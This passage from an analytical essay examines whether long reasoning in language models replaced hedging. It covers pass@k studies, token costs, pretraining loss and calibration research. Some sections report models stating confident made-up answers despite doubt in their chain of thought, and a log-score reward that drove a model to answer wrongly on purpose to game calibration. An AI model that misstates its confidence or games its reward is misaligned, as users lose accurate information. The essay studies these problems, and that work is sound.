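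Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for something like this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

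A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful but adds almost nothing to pass@256. If the training lowers the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, pass@256 on that problem falls from 92% to zero. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest successes on grade-school maths problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

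Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying what the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they had a base model answer 120 AIME problems and replaced its token with the trained model's preferred one only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the hybrid 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. Inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the rest of the gain, so where the model changes course seems to matter.

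The hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's, although the base model had written 96% of each answer. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. Apparently the base model could already carry out most of the individual steps, and the training supplied a small number of decisions about which way to go. DeepSeek's account of R1 is compatible with this. DeepSeek reports that the training text for R1's base model contained a good deal of reasoning, including many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that this gave reinforcement learning plausible candidates to select from.

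Other papers argue that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Standard training has trouble doing this because, as the zero advantages in the GRPO example show, a model learns nothing from a question on which all 16 attempts fail, and those are the questions that require something new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same problem and argues that a well-chosen order of training problems can overcome it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages took a model to a 100% success rate on a family of synthetic puzzles. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model trained on simple subtasks it can already solve may learn to chain them into solutions that the base model never produced. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed results. In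 a short training run, 29 grade-school problems went from wrong to right, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts, but sustained training added modest new ability.

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the leading companies train at a scale that none of these researchers could match. This limited evidence suggests that ordinary training with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already solve sometimes. It also suggests that the training can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, when someone arranges the problems so that at least a few attempts succeed.

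The dispute matters less for premise 3 than it first appears to, because a reasoning model may get all its techniques from the base model and still have to try them out on the particular question. V4-Pro has the same training whether thinking is on or off, yet it scored 94% on the HMMT with thinking on and 31.7% with it off. If training had stored the results of the search in a form the network could read off, turning thinking off would have lowered the score much less.

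### ARC-AGI-3 and mathematical proofs

The strongest 2026 results make it harder to tell what the thinking contributes, because they also depend on what surrounds the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

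| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, more effort generally helped a lot, though "none" did better than "low". With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only half right to credit the harness, because the adapter preserves computation that the model has already done. In the standard harness, the model loses whatever it did not write down and may have to work it out again. The adapter saved some of this repeated work, and ARC Prize found that adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

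The 96.7% at "none" also doesn't come from single-pass answers, because the model makes a long series of moves and sees the result of each. It can therefore test a guess about the rules by acting on it. OpenAI's guide does not list "none" as a setting customers can use on GPT-6 Astra, so it is also unclear how much reasoning the setting switched off. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, the model wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, including a solver for a maze with guards. This is search in the literal sense, but an ordinary program does part of it.

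Scores have risen further since. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, the best competition entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal attributes the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a system to each puzzle as it works.

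In mathematics, the search is often visible. DeepSeek's most compute-intensive set-up for V4 first generates candidate proofs in ordinary language and filters them by having the model check its own work. The surviving candidates then guide an agent that writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The system proposes, checks and discards at every stage. It scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, but that result is for the whole system, and V4 answering by itself would not have had the proof checker.

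Memorisation cannot explain new theorems. Nobody had found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before October 2026, so a model cannot have memorised one, and something or somebody had to search for it. We cannot tell from the finished proof how much of that search took place in the model's chains of thought and how much was done by tools or by the people involved.

### How well "search" fits

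"Instance-specific search" fairly describes what developers got from the extra computation on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as contest maths, programming and formal proofs. It is too narrow to describe everything reasoning models do. If the models consider no alternative in about half or more of their answers, a lot of the extra tokens go to something else, such as carrying out a known method, recalling facts or keeping notes.

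The evidence also does not separate search from plain step-by-step calculation. Switching off a model's thinking removes room for both, so the large gains in the V4 table could come from either. The placeholder tokens in the Countdown experiment do not separate them, because they carry no intermediate results and so are no use for calculation either. A test that did would have to let a model calculate at length while somehow preventing it from trying a second candidate. Until someone runs one, premise 3 is safest in a weaker form: developers bought more computation on the particular question, and on hard, checkable problems a good part of it was search.

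## How much do developers and users pay for it?

Premise 2 is that developers paid far more for computation on each query. There are several kinds of buyer. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek pay to train reasoning models. Application developers, who build products on those models, pay for every token and put up with the delay. End users also put up with the delay, but they pay a subscription or nothing. The case for premise 2 is fairly good for programmers and the laboratories, and much weaker for the general public.

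### The price of one question

In late 2024, OpenAI charged application developers $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. It billed o1's chain of thought as output, although customers could not read it. At those prices, a 500-token answer from GPT-4o would cost half a cent. If o1 wrote a 5,000-token chain of thought before an answer of the same length, the total would be 33 cents. That is 66 times as much, because o1 would use 11 times as many tokens at 6 times the price per token.

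The gap in price per token soon closed. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, a successor to o1, to $8 per million output tokens, matching GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. At that price, the answer costs 4.4 cents with the working and 0.4 cents without it. Tokens were getting cheaper across the market. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task.

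Lower token prices offset much of the cost of the extra thinking. In 2023, the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer cost 3 cents. A customer who moved from GPT-4 to o3 in mid-2025 paid 4.4 cents per answer and got eleven times as many tokens. The same customer could have kept nearly all of the saving from lower token prices by taking a single-pass answer from GPT-4.1, so those who chose o3 paid far more than they had to.

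### Training budgets

DeepSeek's accounts of its training costs are unusually detailed. Turning its base model into R1 cost about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. The base model had cost about $5.6 million at the same rate, so reasoning training added roughly 5%. Both figures exclude staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. The $202,000 paid for R1-Zero's fivefold gain on the AIME, which would be a good buy even for a laboratory that cared only modestly about reasoning.

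Spending on this kind of training then grew quickly. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. If the chart is right, reinforcement learning had grown from a small part of the training bill to about half of it, at least at xAI. This is better evidence for premise 2 than R1 is, because no laboratory would double its training bill without a good reason.

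### Paying for a better first guess

The laboratories were meanwhile still paying for better single passes, which are usually measured by *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over all the tokens in a test text, and lower is better.

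Pretraining therefore rewards a model for giving honest intermediate probabilities, which is close to the thing that laboratories supposedly stopped buying. (It isn't quite the same, since a probability for the next word is not a probability that 2,491 is prime.)

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that tracking progress in pretraining is key to understanding progress in AI, because most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the results for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.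 The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

The slow years seem at first to support premise 2. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning.

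In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for the slow years. gw argues that OpenAI had been trying and failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden drop in 2026 came from fixing those problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once. This fits The Decoder's report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the product of a two-year research effort. If gw is right, OpenAI relied on reasoning partly because its attempts to scale up pretraining were failing. Its spending in those years would then reflect what happened to work in 2024 more than a settled preference for long computation over better first guesses.

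The loss record has some weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Loss also doesn't measure spending, since a better method can lower it at the same cost. Raschka would therefore like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

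In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve for Anthropic's models that, like OpenAI's, falls over time. Kaplan stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so these gains are separate from anything the models learned about reasoning at length.

Improving the answers a model gives without reasoning can replace some reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without a chain of thought. But pretraining also supports reasoning, since o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Spending on a base model is therefore partly spending on the reasoning models built from it, and nobody outside the laboratory can say in what proportion.

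### What passes through OpenRouter

The broadest public evidence on application developers comes from the OpenRouter study, in which Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens without access to the text. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the tokens in early 2025 and more than half by November. The average completion (everything a model writes in response to one request) grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mostly because of reasoning tokens.

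The "more than half" figure counts every token in a request that goes to a reasoning model, including the customer's own prompt, so it doesn't show that people pay for reasoning most of the time. Prompts had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 on average, and programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000. If nine requests of 2,000 tokens each go to an ordinary model and one request of 20,000 tokens goes to a reasoning model, the reasoning model handles 53% of the tokens but only 10% of the requests, even if it does almost no reasoning.

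Programming went from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% later in the year. Long prompts full of code could therefore account for a good part of the rise. The study is also largely about programmers, who can check an answer by running it more often than most workers can.

The completions are a more direct measure of reasoning, and they average only 400 tokens, whereas chains of 15,000 tokens are common on AIME problems. Their length may vary a lot between requests, though. If 97% of requests got 150 tokens and the other 3% got 8,500, the average would also be 400. A programming agent may also split one task into dozens of requests with a little thinking in each, so the total reasoning for a task could be much longer than the average request suggests.

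Some of this traffic was free or cheap. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 carried more reasoning traffic than any other model, even after Aubakirova and colleagues excluded the period when it was free. They attribute this partly to its competitive price. They don't mention excluding free use from the headline share. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter, which sells access to models, and the other two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. They acknowledge that data from one platform is partial and misses most corporate contracts or models that people run on their own machines.

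The study also reports that a model that costs 10% less gets only about 0.5–0.7% more use, which the researchers take as a sign that buyers are not very sensitive to price. This conclusion is less certain than it looks because the study compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better. If vendors set prices in line with quality, usage could look unrelated to price even if every customer were very sensitive to it.

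Data on individual models are somewhat more informative. Customers paid nearly $2 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 13 times as much as for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and used it about one and a half times as much. People clearly pay for quality, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer with or without extended thinking, and the study does not separate the two. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that computes for longer on each question, cost about $35 per million tokens and got less than a thousandth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use. Some of that gap is because GPT-5 Pro had only just come out, but few people seem to have wanted the deepest computation available at that price.

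Default settings also hint at demand, since vendors presumably choose them to suit most customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to application developers in November 2025, more than a year after o1-preview, the default reasoning effort was "none", and developers who wanted reasoning had to turn it on. Some 2026 models always reason, a newer policy that may be partly due to falling prices and the growth of agents.

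### $2,400 a day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. ITPro reported that some researchers use $7,000 worth of AI a day. Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's analysis of that title for Epoch AI. Use has also grown outside research. By OpenAI's own count, median use of output tokens between November 2025 and June 2026 rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

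Most of this is the work of *agents*, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running programs and reacting to the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of the researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier figure of 3.1 workdays, explains that the count includes agents that other agents start. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 workdays gives about $53 an hour for each agent. (This is rough, because one figure is a median and the other an average.)

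An agent's bill contains a lot besides reasoning. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug, and at each step it rereads 50,000 tokens of code and history and writes 500 tokens. In total, it reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the reading costs $30 and the writing $1.50. Vendors usually give a large discount on text that the model has recently read, which might reduce the reading cost to about $3, still twice the cost of the writing. The written tokens include code and commands as well as chains of thought.

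So the $2,400 is poor evidence of demand for long chains of thought. It is better evidence of demand for computation per query, if we treat a whole task as one query and include the search that agents do through their actions. OpenAI's researchers evidently think such tasks justify a lot of computing.

Its dollar value is harder to estimate. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own use, but it does use electricity and chip time, and it gives up whatever else it could have trained or sold with the same chips. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, but the trade was hypothetical.

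A company that sells tokens is also an unusual customer for them, and there are signs of resistance elsewhere. According to an ITPro headline, Microsoft has joined a growing list of companies cracking down on "tokenmaxxing", or running up token use for its own sake, and is rewriting its internal guidance to reduce rising costs. This suggests that a good part of the recent growth in tokens was not worth the price to the people paying for it, though it doesn't mean Microsoft wants its staff to go back to single-pass answers.

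### What ChatGPT's users chose

ChatGPT's subscriptions were an early test of what end users would pay. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, ten times the price of the Plus plan, on the same day it released the full version of o1. Pro's main attraction was a version of o1 that computed for longer. Some people bought it, though it also came with much higher usage limits on everything else.

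When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT an automatic router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Previously, users picked a model from a menu. A few days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

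The earlier 7% figure seems to count against premise 2. Plus subscribers had already paid their $20 for the month, so they could use a reasoning model at no extra charge if they were willing to wait, yet on a typical day 93% of them did not use one. This could be partly because OpenAI limited how often subscribers could use its best reasoning models, the names on the menu were confusing, and many people probably never opened it. Many of their questions were also easy. Someone who wants a recipe or a politer email gains little from five minutes of computation, so we would expect low usage even among people who would gladly wait for help with a proof.

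The jump to 24% is weaker evidence of demand, because the router chose when to use reasoning. It shows that OpenAI thought reasoning was worth using on many more questions than users had been choosing it for.

OpenAI then partly reversed itself. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, so their questions went to a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose reasoning themselves. The decision might reflect OpenAI's costs as much as its users' impatience with slower answers, since free users do not repay what the company spends on reasoning. Either way, OpenAI was not willing to keep paying for reasoning by default for this very large group of people.

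### Several improvements for one price

A company that replaced its 2024 chatbot with a 2026 agent and now pays ten times as much is paying for a better base model, longer reasoning, tools, and room for far more text in each prompt, but its bill shows only the total. Assigning reasoning a share of that cost based on how much it improved the results would require separating its effect from the others. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. The best fit was a pair of separate trends, with reasoning models starting from a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. However, the later reasoning models also had better base models and tools, so reasoning may not account for all of the faster improvement.

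A deeper problem is that each improvement increases the gain from the other. Suppose an old base model scores 20 on a test without thinking and 30 with it, while a new base model scores 30 without thinking and 70 with it. The two changes together gain 50 points. Thinking contributes 10 of those points if we add it before the new base model, and 40 if we add it after. Both calculations are correct, so thinking accounts for either a fifth or four fifths of the gain.

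The value of a thousand tokens of thinking may depend on the model that produces them. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but two broader indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. If METR is right, no fixed share of the price can be assigned to reasoning.

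Effort settings can help isolate demand for deeper computation. A customer who turns the effort up from low to high on one model keeps the same base model, tools and price per token, but pays for more tokens and waits longer. Vendors have records of these choices. A better test would be to assign customers different defaults at random and record who switches back. Aubakirova and colleagues could do neither because they counted models, not settings. The 2026 models that always reason make this demand harder to measure, since customers who want the best model cannot buy it with reasoning turned off.

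Without that test, premise 2 is reasonably well supported for work that is long and easy to check, above all programming. Application developers there had cheap, fast models available but still sent much of their work to reasoning models, and the laboratories spent heavily to build them. The premise is not well supported as a claim about everyone who asks an AI a question. The laboratories also kept spending on better first guesses rather than giving them up to pay for longer reasoning.

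Even perfect records of effort settings wouldn't show why users chose them. Two programmers can have the same bill when one turned the effort up because the fast model's answer was explicitly uncertain, and the other because its code came with no warning of a problem and then crashed.

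## Was hedging what reasoning replaced?

Models that answered immediately usually gave a definite answer even when they were unsure, partly because of how developers tested and trained them. This undercuts Premise 4, that search replaced hedging, because these models mostly didn't hedge. Reasoning models have kept much of this habit, though researchers have trained small models both to search and to report their remaining doubt fairly honestly.

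### What models did before they could reason at length

The best hedges were in the probabilities that base models gave to possible next tokens. Pretraining makes these probabilities fairly well calibrated. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a kind of continuation that turns up only half the time. Its average loss on whether the continuation turns up is 0.780 nats. Lowering the 70% to 50% would cut that to 0.693, so training pushes the probability down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally and reprints OpenAI's chart for GPT-4. The chart shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the reinforcement learning that followed made it less so.

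Researchers usually measure this with *calibration error*. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A model that always states 95% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.35. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 0.7 for GPT-4 before that training, on part of an exam-style test. The figure is apparently in percentage points, which would mean its calibration was close to perfect.

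This history is the best argument for premise 4, since GPT-4 once had good probabilities and later training damaged them. But they were probabilities over tokens, which ChatGPT users never saw. Good probabilities also don't stop a model from guessing. A base model that has no information about a person's birthday should give each date a probability of 1/365. It is then perfectly calibrated, but the date it writes is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues generalize this, showing that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

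Later training could have taught models to turn such flat probabilities into "I don't know". In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of thought, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

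The letter count involves computational uncertainty, and R1's reasoning replaced V3's confident wrong answer. For a model that never learned the date, at least, the birthday is a case of data uncertainty. V3 should have abstained on that question, but it guessed again.

Asking for a probability didn't help much. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model, answered trivia questions and placed its confidence in one of ten bins. It chose one of the top two bins, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of its answers, but was right 72% of the time. This fits GPT-4o's results on OpenAI's SimpleQA, where it declined to answer only about 1% of questions.

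Ordinary models did hedge on some kinds of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer. Some models abstained almost every time they should have on a set of "known unknowns", questions whose answers nobody knows, while some almost never did on a set of medical questions. The models may have learned to recognise a type of question that calls for "nobody knows" without learning to report their own doubt. Either way, more computation would not have answered the known unknowns, so search could not have replaced those hedges.

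### Why guessing paid

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is a large part of why models present guesses as confident answers. Developers compete on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

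Verifiable-reward training applies the same rule directly to the model. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 answers to one question were correct. If one of the other 12 had been "I don't know", its advantage would have been −0.58, the same as for a wrong answer, and training would have made it less likely. A lucky guess would have had an advantage of +1.73.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer is then worth

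p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 70% sure would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would expect +0.2 and should answer. These are the stakes of the chemist's decision about the compound, divided by 100. Some human exams have used penalties of this kind, including the American SAT in earlier years.

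The argument shows that a developer who optimises for these benchmarks will get a model that guesses. It doesn't show that benchmarks were the main cause, since customers may have liked confident answers too. Kalai and colleagues offer no evidence on what customers wanted. If customers had already turned away from honest hedges before 2024, that would be evidence against demand for a predictor that hedges, even if reasoning models had nothing to do with it.

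Reasoning does not remove the incentive either. When the search fails, a right-or-wrong reward still pays for a guess.

### Do reasoning models hedge less?

*AbstentionBench* contains the clearest case of reasoning displacing hedges. Its questions come from 20 datasets, and many lack a fact that the answer depends on. One asks how much medicine to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. For mathematics, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were derived from, and abstention fell even in maths and science. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

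The model often expressed doubt in its chain of thought, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

Both of those reasoning models learned from examples of other models' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The verifiable-reward stage reduced abstention, as we would expect from the sums above.

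Reasoning training did displace some hedges. But when a question depends on a dog's weight and doesn't give it, no amount of search can find the answer. On questions like this, the training replaced a correct hedge with an invented answer, which is not what developers wanted from it.

Yoon and colleagues reached a more favourable result by asking models how sure they were. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same families on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the trivia questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129, while a reasoning model built on the same network had 0.042, with almost the same accuracy. (The paper prints identical figures for two of the six reasoning models on every dataset, which looks like a copying mistake. Without one of them, reasoning models would still be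 ahead in at least 27 of 30 comparisons.)

The ordinary models in this study also wrote some working, so their answers were not single-pass. Yoon and colleagues therefore cut off the reasoning model's thinking, and its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.150. They also edited its chains of thought to keep only the steps that led to the final answer, removing detours and second thoughts. The error was then 0.161, about as bad as with no thinking. Trying alternatives evidently improved calibration more than length did, and adding the word "Wait" to make the model think longer did not reliably help.

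Mei and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models' wrong answers often came with a stated confidence above 85%. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On the science questions in GPQA, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut the calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error grew. Averaged over all the tests, more reasoning improved calibration, although the paper's summary stresses growing overconfidence.

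They also looked separately at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. As effort went from low to high, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated model can show this pattern.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. After thinking longer, it keeps its answer on 50 of them, now with 90% confidence, and gets 45 right. It changes its answer on the other 50, with 70% confidence, and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy throughout. But on the 5 questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence rises from 60% to 90%. Looking only at questions a model got wrong both times selects for cases in which thinking misled it. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem.

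### Why the studies disagree

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models hedge without being asked, while Yoon and colleagues always asked for a numerical confidence. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other. Its chain of thought may contain plenty of doubt that appears in the final answer, as "65%" for example, only when the instructions require a confidence.

The study by Mei and colleagues did not include ordinary models for comparison. Reasoning models can be overconfident but less so than the models they replaced. Yoon and colleagues themselves found that R1-Distill-Qwen, the reasoning model in the trivia comparison, rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

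The measured effect on calibration also depends on the test. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other tests. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, whose error fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on maths tests but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other tests.

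After plain training, Damani and colleagues' model gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence of 90–100%. If a model always states 95%, its calibration error is 95% minus its accuracy. The error therefore shrinks on the kind of question that training made it better at, even though the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. On other questions, its accuracy stays the same or falls while its confidence rises.

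This also suggests why the models tested by Yoon and colleagues did better. Their calibration came from trying alternatives in long chains of thought, whereas the plainly trained model of Damani and colleagues averaged only 92 tokens per HotpotQA answer, which left little room to try alternatives.

### Rewarding honesty along with correctness

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might fix it. Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. Their method, called RLCR, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between q and that score. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

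p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero when q = p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. Putting q = p into the formula gives p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to pick the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours accuracy as well as calibration.

RLCR also rewards search. A model limited to quick checks on 2,491 should answer "not prime, 52%", which earns 0.52², or 0.27, on average. A model that carries out the divisions can answer "not prime, 100%" and earn 1. The search therefore gains 0.73 under RLCR, compared with 0.48 under a reward for correctness alone. In general, settling a question gains 1 − p² under RLCR and 1 − p under plain training, so the gain under RLCR is never smaller. For the bent coin, "heads, two thirds" earns 0.44 on average however long the model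 computes, so RLCR provides no incentive for further computation.

The squared penalty is important here. With a logarithmic score instead, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn exactly 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

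Damani and colleagues tested this on a small game in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which left it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, scoring 59.5%. Rewarding only calibration on HotpotQA brought accuracy to zero when the reward applied to the whole response.

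For the main HotpotQA experiment, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the training questions, so the model had to handle data uncertainty as well as combine facts. Compared with plain training, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. Prompting the plainly trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

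They also tested a reward for abstaining, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Under this rule, a model should answer whenever p is above 0.5. This is the proposal from Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5, on a different scale. The resulting model got 62.1% right, but its calibration error was 0.31.

The comparison is a little unfair to abstention, because the researchers measured calibration with a prompt that told the model never to abstain. Still, a reward with one threshold teaches a model only which side of the threshold it is on, so we would not expect it to learn to tell 60% from 90%. Damani and colleagues also warn that rewarding abstention can discourage exploration. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, trying earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so the model may stop trying before it has learned to solve the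 problem.

### Does honesty cost accuracy?

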